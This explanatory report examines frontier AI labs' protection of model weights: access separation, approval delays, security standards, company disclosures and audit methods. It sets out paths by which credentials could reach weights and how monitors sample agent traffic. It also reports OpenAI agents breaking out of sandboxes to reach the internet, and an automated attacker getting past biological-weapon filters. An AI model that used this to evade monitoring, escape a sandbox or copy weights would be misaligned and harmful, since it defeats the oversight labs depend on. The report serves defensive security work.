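OpenAI has since added a central service, Control Room, which places different burdens on researchers. They must link every job in which a model acts as an agent to an approved safety case, and research models stop producing output if the service fails (Raj, *Stopped in 35 secs*, 2026).

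In November 2026, Anthropic said it had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the protection of its weights and the model's alignment. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and plans to move more of its research into similar environments. The company had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security and monitoring projects, and was moving more than 100 others.

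Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the delay could grow if the company was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Smaller experiments continued, however, and would make up some but by no means all of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

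Outsiders can't check the six-week figure. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a skeptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because Anthropic had already told investors in an October filing that it had delayed pretraining by more than a month to protect its weights from theft, and a false statement in the filing would carry legal risk.

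### The cost of waiting for approval

Moving research into a new environment is mostly a one-time cost. Approvals cost a little every day. Under systems like OpenAI's AccessManager, grants expire and researchers have to ask again. Suppose the invented lab's 20 readers each make three requests a day and wait 15 minutes for each one. Together they lose

20 × 3 × 15 minutes = 900 minutes = 15 hours

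a day, or about 9% of their time if each works eight hours. These inputs are illustrative. The real loss is smaller if people do something useful while they wait, and larger if each interruption makes them lose their train of thought.

Longer grants cut the waiting but leave access open for longer. Suppose each of the three daily requests covers two hours of work:

| Length of a grant | Requests a week, all readers | Hours of waiting a week, all readers | Hours a week that each account has access |
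|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | 300 | 75 | 30 |
| One ten-hour working day | 100 | 25 | 50 |
| One week | 20 | 5 | 168 |

An attacker who takes over an account at 3 a.m. on a Sunday already has access if grants last a week. If grants last only two hours, the attacker would have to make a new request, which an approver would probably find odd at that hour.

The lab can avoid much of this trade-off by separating the approval from the session. A second person approves a week of work, and the reader touches a hardware security key to open each two-hour session. If each touch takes ten seconds, 300 touches a week add 50 minutes to the five hours of waiting. A thief who controls the reader's laptop can still wait for the reader to open a session and then use it.

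Automatic approval also helps. If the access service can approve four-fifths of the requests because they run reviewed programs whose output stays on the restricted machines, the original 15 hours fall to three. People then check 12 requests a day instead of 60, and probably check each one more carefully.

A 15-minute average can hide a few very long waits. If three of the 60 daily requests arrive in the evening and sit for 12 hours until an approver comes in, they add 36 hours of delay, more than twice the total for the other 57. Waiting can also waste machine time. If the orchestrator reserves 512 accelerators for a job before anyone has approved its grant, a 15-minute wait wastes 128 accelerator-hours. The lab can prevent this without weakening security by requesting the grant before the job joins the queue.

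On these numbers, a disruptive move to the restricted environment would waste far more of researchers' time than the daily wait for approvals. A two-week pause that left all 20 readers with nothing to do would lose the lab 1,600 hours, as much as 107 days of waiting. A lab can avoid most of that loss by building the restricted environment and its prepared jobs before it closes the old route. OpenAI could not do this in July, because its agents had already broken out.

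Delays also weaken security, because people look for ways around them. A researcher with a deadline may ask for the broadest grant available, leave a session open overnight, borrow a colleague's account or keep a copy of the weights somewhere more convenient. Each workaround adds a path to the reach graph that won't be on the lab's list.

### Safety research and exceptions

Strict separation could slow safety research more than other research. Interpretability and some alignment work depend on direct access to weights, while many people who build products or write tests need only the model's outputs. The newest models, which safety researchers most need to understand, will also have the tightest controls. If the controls delay this work while a lab keeps making its models more capable, they could reduce the risk of weight theft but increase the risk from models that are poorly understood.

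Some people who want much better security also worry about speed. Thiergart, who co-leads the SL5 effort, said in the 2025 talk that the extreme compartmentalization typical of American insider-threat programs would bring "prohibitive productivity costs". That is an opinion without figures to support it. According to techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's filing also warned investors that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors.

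A lab can reduce the harm by moving safety work first. OpenAI gave safety and alignment jobs priority when it moved research to its new environments. These jobs had to meet the same security standard as everything else but spent less time in the queue.

Exempting safety work from the rules would be riskier. Anthropic has a similar exemption in a different rule. It waits 14 days before using a new frontier model for research that would make future models more capable, but alignment, security and safety work can start at once. techtrenches.dev objects that the company alone decides which work qualifies. A more basic problem with exemptions for weight access is that a thief could describe any job as safety research. An exemption should depend on what the job can do, whatever its stated purpose.

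#### Sensitivity tiers

Under the SL5 draft, each organization sets the capability level above which a model needs full protection, so the invented lab could protect its less capable models less strictly. It could train a 10-billion-weight model by the same methods as its large one. The small model would take up 20 gigabytes, and losing it would do far less damage. Researchers could run any code they liked on it interactively, and would need review only to repeat a promising experiment on the large model. This works badly for behavior that appears only in large models, including some of the most important behavior to study.

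Fine-tuned checkpoints belong in at least as high a tier as the original model, even if they look like minor side projects, because each contains nearly everything a thief would want from the original.

Thiergart and colleagues also sort people into tiers. Their five levels run from ordinary corporate staff to the custodians of the weights, with obligations increasing at higher levels. Staff at the lowest level sign a standard confidentiality agreement, those at the fourth must report their travel, and custodians accept restrictions that continue after they leave the company. The lab rescreens staff every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. At least one custodian must take part whenever two people authorize an operation on weights, so having very few custodians creates a new bottleneck. If a lab had two custodians and 60 requests a day, each would have to judge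 30, or six if the lab approved routine requests automatically.

#### Narrow exceptions

Some research can't be done with a prepared job or a small model. Google already makes an exception to its code check for machine-learning code that changes constantly. An AI lab will probably need a similar exception, and a broader one will weaken security more.

Suppose five of the invented lab's 20 readers study interpretability. The lab could let them run unreviewed code on one checkpoint, using dedicated machines that together can send out at most 10 GB a day. With 99.9% confidence in each person, the chance that at least one of the five leaks or misuses the weights is 0.5%, compared with 2% if all 20 had the same freedom. At that rate of transfer, a thief would need 200 days to take out the full 2 TB, or 50 days for a copy compressed to a quarter of the size. That gives the security team some time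 to notice, if someone is watching the traffic and the researchers can't raise the limit themselves.

An exception like this should expire, say after a month, and the researcher should have to explain what the reviewed programs could not do. If several people keep renewing their exceptions for the same reason, the lab should probably build a prepared job that meets that need.

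## What labs disclose and what security standards ask for

Labs have to choose which controls to adopt, and outsiders want to know whether they have adopted them. Published standards only partly help, because they often ask for encrypted weights and a second person's approval but rarely for controls that would stop someone who can submit jobs from using a job to reach the weights.

### What the standards ask for

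The table compares four documents. RAND's benchmarks are voluntary recommendations from a research organization. The SL5 standard is a preliminary draft. NIST SP 800-53, a catalog of security controls, is mandatory for US federal agencies but binds AI labs only if a contract requires it. The fourth document is the safety and security chapter of the EU's general-purpose AI code of practice. Signing the code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to protect them with adequate cybersecurity, and following the code is one way to show compliance.

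A dash means that there is no known explicit request for the control. Broader rules about limiting access may still cover it.

| Control | RAND's benchmarks (voluntary) | SL5 standard (draft) | NIST SP 800-53 (voluntary for labs) | EU code (voluntary, supports a binding law) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scheduling and weight-access identities | — | Not by name, but only tested and signed code may run near weights | Separation of duties, which each organization defines for itself | Not by name, but only people and software that need weights may access them |
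| Expiring grants | — | — | Automatic removal of temporary accounts | — |
| Two-party authorization | Yes, from SL3 | Yes, with at least one custodian | Yes, for actions the organization chooses | — |
| Encryption with separately held keys | At SL4 and SL5, a key kept inside an enclave | Keys kept on the accelerator, away from the host | Encryption, with an option to keep the keys away from an outside provider | Encryption, with keys in protected hardware |
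| Split keys | — | One of two options | — | — |
| Per-shard keys | — | — | — | — |

The dashes for the SL5 standard mean less than the others because Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, and they expect labs to add most of the controls in existing high-security standards. Their draft is also the only one of the four known to mention split keys. They ask labs to enforce dual authorization through "cryptographic split-knowledge mechanisms or multi-party authorization workflows". Because of the "or", a lab could comply with approval software alone, without splitting keys.

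NIST's wording leaves even more for the lab to decide. The rule on two-party authorization reads "Enforce dual authorization for", followed by a blank that each organization fills in with its own list of actions. NIST suggests rotating approvers to reduce the risk of collusion, and warns about requiring two people where safety depends on an immediate response. Similarly, under the rule on separation of duties, each organization lists the duties that different people must perform and sets access rights to match.

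A lab could therefore meet most of these requests and still let everyone who submits jobs reach the weights through a shared training account, as the invented lab originally did. Separation of duties would prevent this only if the lab had listed starting jobs and reading weights as duties to keep apart.

The table omits NIST's July 2026 draft because it analyzes threats and makes basic recommendations but doesn't set out controls. Guo and Tomlinson describe it as groundwork for later guidelines on the computing environment. The draft leaves personnel, the supply chain and the building to a related project. Organizations outside government may use the draft voluntarily.

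The stricter standards may also come too late. The task force behind the SL5 draft wants labs to be able to reach that level by 2028 or 2029. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) considers it plausible that AI could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027. In *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force expects that labs on their present course will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

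### What OpenAI and Anthropic say they do

Companies choose most of what they disclose about weight security. California's law on frontier AI requires large developers to publish a framework that covers how they protect unreleased weights, but it doesn't tell them which controls to use. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's framework under that law and a public summary of the one it keeps under the EU code. Anthropic's main policy is voluntary, and the company deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

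| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scheduling and weight-access identities | Separate controls in a 2024 post; current framework silent | Silent |
| Expiring grants | Yes in the 2024 post; current framework silent | Yes |
| Two-party authorization | Yes, "multi-party approval" | Yes |
| Encryption | Yes, in storage and in transit; silent on who holds the keys | Yes; silent on who holds the keys |
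| Split keys | Silent | Silent |
| Per-shard keys | Silent | Silent |

A company may have a control it doesn't disclose. OpenAI calls its list non-exhaustive, and both companies have reasons to withhold details that could help attackers. But outsiders can't count on an undisclosed control being in place, or object if the company drops it.

OpenAI describes its controls on weights in a few sentences, which list encryption, approvals, multi-factor authentication, detailed logging and continuous monitoring. Only authorized staff may use interfaces to the weights of unreleased models, and the company limits how fast they can use those interfaces. The wording is sometimes loose, as when OpenAI says it "may" monitor and log the granting of access, which would allow it not to.

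OpenAI also says it runs models in sandboxes that restrict outbound connections by default. The framework is undated. If that control was in force in July 2026, it did not stop the company's agents from reaching the internet.

Anthropic has published more. When it introduced its current protections in May 2025, it said they included more than 100 new controls and that 5.2% of its employees worked on security or closely related jobs. In one of the six kinds of attack it planned for, someone with limited but legitimate access expands that access until they reach the weights. An orchestration credential poses this danger, although Anthropic does not mention job scheduling.

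Anthropic considered its most unusual control to be a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold weights. The first version was preliminary, but Anthropic hoped eventually to set the limit so low that even an attacker who had broken into much of the company would have trouble copying a model unnoticed. To build it, the company also had to find out where its data was going.

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report lists ten controls, all named on ai.rud.is. Two could directly limit the use of a stolen cloud credential. People with powerful cloud accounts must sign in again every hour, and the cloud rejects powerful operations from unapproved network locations. A thief using a stolen session from home would fail the second check. An AI agent already running on the cluster might pass it, and could copy much of a model within the hour if no other limit applies.

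Anthropic has considered something close to full separation. In 2024, it published non-binding plans to give researchers good tools that don't provide direct access to weights (Anthropic, 2026). *Previous goals* (Anthropic, 2026) shows that in February 2026 the company was considering a pilot in which all work with its models, including internal research and training, would go through programming interfaces instead of the raw weights. It was also considering a study of whether confidential computing could cover all of model research and development. In April, it selected two other projects instead.

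One of the two Anthropic did choose was a prototype research environment under extreme security. In May, it was skeptical that isolated networks would be practical within one to two years. By October, it had built prototype environments and run jobs in them to measure how much productivity they lost, and it planned to run models for use in isolated environments "in the near future". It has not published the measurements. The prototype mostly left out physical security.

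As part of a broader effort to harden its systems, Anthropic aims to complete "a strong majority" of its planned improvements by July 2027. This is a public goal rather than a firm promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to keeping protections at least as strong as those of May 2025. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends industry-wide security roughly in line with RAND's SL4, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

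### Google DeepMind and other developers

Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on AI safety sets out aims for protecting weights, such as giving people access only for as long as they need it. Google has also published detailed accounts of how its orchestrator checks code and how its storage encrypts data. Those accounts cover Google's systems in general, and no known public description covers how the checks and encryption apply to Gemini's weights, or whether the people who run the orchestrator could also obtain the keys.

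Other developers, including Meta, xAI and the leading Chinese labs, have no known public account of how they separate job scheduling from weight access. Some of them publish the weights of many models, so theft is a concern only for their unreleased ones.

### Who Anthropic's security standard leaves out

Anthropic calls its May 2025 protections the AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Security Standard. It is meant to make the company highly protected against most attackers who try to steal model weights, and it specifies which attackers it covers.

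| Covered | Not covered |
|---|---|
| Activist hackers, criminal groups and terrorist organizations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources |
| Corporate espionage teams | State programs that specifically target Anthropic |
| State programs that use broad, untargeted techniques | Insiders working for a state |
| "Basic" insiders | "Sophisticated" insiders |

A sophisticated insider is anyone, regardless of skill, who has standing access to the systems that process weights or may request temporary access to them. All other insiders are basic, even highly skilled engineers.

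The definition matters for job scheduling because it refers to systems that process weights, not to the weights themselves. In the invented lab's original design, all 300 submitters could run code on such systems, so under a standard like Anthropic's, the lab would arguably not have promised to withstand threats from any of them. Once the lab reserves separate machines for weights, the 280 people who can't use or request access to those machines become basic insiders, and the promise covers threats from them. Anthropic has not said how many of its own employees count as basic insiders.

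Anthropic changed this part of the standard on May 14, 2025, about a week before it announced that the protections were in place. The earlier text had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic called the revision minor. Critics objected that the company had weakened the standard just before it had to meet it, and that outsiders couldn't tell how many employees the new exclusion covered.

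#### Cloud providers' staff

A separate dispute concerns people outside Anthropic. The standard covers corporate espionage teams, which would include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. Amazon and Google also run data centers that process Anthropic's weights. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that senior people at those two companies could walk up to the machines and probably log in to them. Unless Anthropic has negotiated unusual protections, it would then be exposed to an attacker that its own standard covers.

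Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied briefly that the May 2025 change addressed these concerns. His reply makes sense only if people at a cloud provider count as insiders. The critics reject this reading because "insider" normally means a company's own employees and contractors.

Another Anthropic employee gave a different answer, as a personal impression and not an official position. The employee thought that the standard does cover partners' staff who can physically access machines but aren't authorized to read weights, and that Anthropic is highly protected against them.

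The two replies are hard to reconcile. A data-center technician who can touch a machine that runs Claude seems to have access to a system that processes weights, which would make the technician a sophisticated insider under the published definition. Perhaps Anthropic still counts an ordinary technician as a basic insider and a senior executive as a sophisticated one.

The critics' reading of the text is more natural, but their claim that cloud staff could take the weights is weaker, because it rests on how data centers usually work rather than on any known incident or inspection. Anthropic requires companies that host its models to have equivalent protections, including role-based access, audit logs, code review by several people and defenses against insiders. It hasn't published evidence of how well those protections work. Working confidential computing would largely prevent staff who can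 only log in from taking the weights, though someone with physical access to the machine might still attack the hardware.

Anthropic still excludes sophisticated insiders and the most capable state attackers from those its protection of weights is meant to withstand. According to ai.rud.is, the August 2026 risk report acknowledges that neither Anthropic nor any other frontier developer can yet stop them. It also warns that the problem is growing as the company adds computing capacity from providers whose security varies. OpenAI has attracted less criticism on this point, perhaps partly because its framework does not name the attackers that its protection of weights should withstand, which makes it harder to show that the company has broken its commitment.

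### Computing reach from a lab's real permissions

An outsider with read-only access to a lab's settings could check separation without attempting a break-in. The check computes the reach of every orchestration credential:

1. Export the settings directly from the orchestrator, the cloud account, the storage service, the access service and the key service. A summary prepared by the lab could leave out the permissions that matter.
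2. Turn each setting into a rule of the form "whoever controls all of these things can obtain that one". Add rules for who can change the settings.
3. Start with one orchestration credential and add everything that the rules allow. Repeat with the larger set until it stops growing.
4. See whether the final set contains readable weights.
5. Do the same for every other orchestration credential.

In symbols, for a credential *c*,

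H₀ = {*c*}

Hₖ₊₁ = Hₖ ∪ { *v* : some rule gives *v* to anyone who controls a set *P*, and *P* ⊆ Hₖ }

The reach of *c* is H once it stops growing. Because *P* can contain several things, the calculation handles steps that need both encrypted shards and their keys.

Suppose the invented lab has added all its new controls, but an engineer has let the deployment pipeline edit the access service's policy to make updates easier. The pipeline has also left a token on an ordinary worker machine. Starting from any submitter's credential, the calculation adds one link at a time:

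- The first pass adds the worker machine.
- The second adds the pipeline token.
- The third adds control of the access policy.
- The fourth adds the encrypted shards and the data keys.
- The fifth adds the weights.

A reviewer checking these permissions one by one might approve each of them, but the calculation would show that all 300 credentials can be used to reach the weights. Open-source tools such as BloodHound, for Microsoft's directory service, and KubeHound, for Kubernetes, already do similar work for ordinary companies, but an auditor would have to add rules for a lab's own access and key services.

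A permission graph covers only the access its rules describe, and won't show an unknown software flaw or a password in someone's notes. It also goes out of date whenever someone changes a setting, so a lab would need to repeat the calculation at least daily. The lab could safely publish the number of credentials that reach the weights without publishing the paths.

### Starting from a planted credential

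A practical exercise can find paths that the calculation misses. The lab creates an ordinary submitter's account and gives its credential to a team of testers, who have, say, a week to reach a checkpoint. The target can be a fake checkpoint, made of 64 encrypted shards of random numbers and protected by the same rules as a real one, to avoid exposing a real model. The lab's security team shouldn't know when the exercise starts.

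The testers record how far they get, when the first alert appears, and when somebody acts on it. In OpenAI's July incident, responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the first alert. A lab that measured only the time to the first alert would have missed that delay and counted the incident as a success.

One failed attempt proves little. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, the highest success rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

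1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

That is about 26% after ten attempts and 9.5% after 30. These figures apply only to attackers no better than the testers. AI agents could make many more attempts cheaply, but copies of the same agent may all miss the same attack path.

Anthropic's 2024 plans included simulated insider attacks and fake model weights that raise an alarm when someone accesses them. By May 2025, the company said it used red teams and decoys. OpenAI also says it uses red teams. Neither company has published results showing whether a tester with an orchestration credential reached weights.

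OpenAI's timeline of the July incident is the closest thing to a published result, but the incident was not a planned test, and OpenAI did not say whether the agents could have reached model weights.

### Alerts on unusual key requests

A key service is a good place to look for theft because it receives few requests. If 100 jobs at the invented lab each load a checkpoint once a day, and each load requires 64 data keys, the service handles 6,400 requests a day. A program can compare every request with the list of running jobs and check the grant, the approved program and the machine. A general anomaly detector that wrongly flagged one request in a thousand would produce about six false alarms a day. Requests with no matching job should be much rarer, and the only legitimate reason to request the fake checkpoint's key is an exercise.

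It is important to check every key request, not just a sample. According to ai.rud.is, one of Anthropic's monitors for internal AI use checks 25% of the consequential actions by common coding agents, but 0.2% of other internal traffic that uses tools. Those monitors are meant to detect bad behavior by models, not key theft. If a lab sampled key requests at 0.2%, someone who requested all 64 keys would have about a 12% chance of appearing in the sample.

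An auditor can test the alerts by sending forged requests at random times and counting how many the lab notices. Some forgeries should look almost valid, such as a request from a real job for a checkpoint its submitter isn't authorized to access. The alerts will still miss a thief who takes over an approved job, because the lab expects that job's requests.

No lab appears to have published how often its alerts catch unauthorized key requests. However, a METR employee tested a related system, spending three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's monitoring of its internal AI use. The employee found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

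### Independent audits

OpenAI and Anthropic both cite SOC 2 Type II audits and ISO 27001 certification. These show that a company has a working security program and that outside auditors have examined controls within an agreed scope. They don't necessarily establish whether a researcher's job can read an unreleased model.

Anthropic has gone further by hiring outsiders to examine the initial design of its ASL-3 controls. The company says they made "important suggestions" for improving it, but it didn't publish them. In a useful audit of separation, the auditor would choose the starting credentials, run the reach calculation and the exercises, and publish a few numbers, such as how many credentials reached weights before and after the lab made repairs.

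Secrecy doesn't fully explain why such figures are missing, because a lab could report on weight access without explaining how to repeat the attacks. Anthropic published results this way in October 2026 for a different kind of security test, in which its automated attacker tried to get past the filters that block help with biological weapons. The attacker matched or beat the best human attempts in all 24 comparisons.

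Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators, who would have deeper access to its models and internal information than outside evaluators usually get. It plans to publish a policy proposal on this by December 15, 2026. An embedded evaluator could run the reach calculation on live settings if the agreed access includes the orchestrator and the key service.
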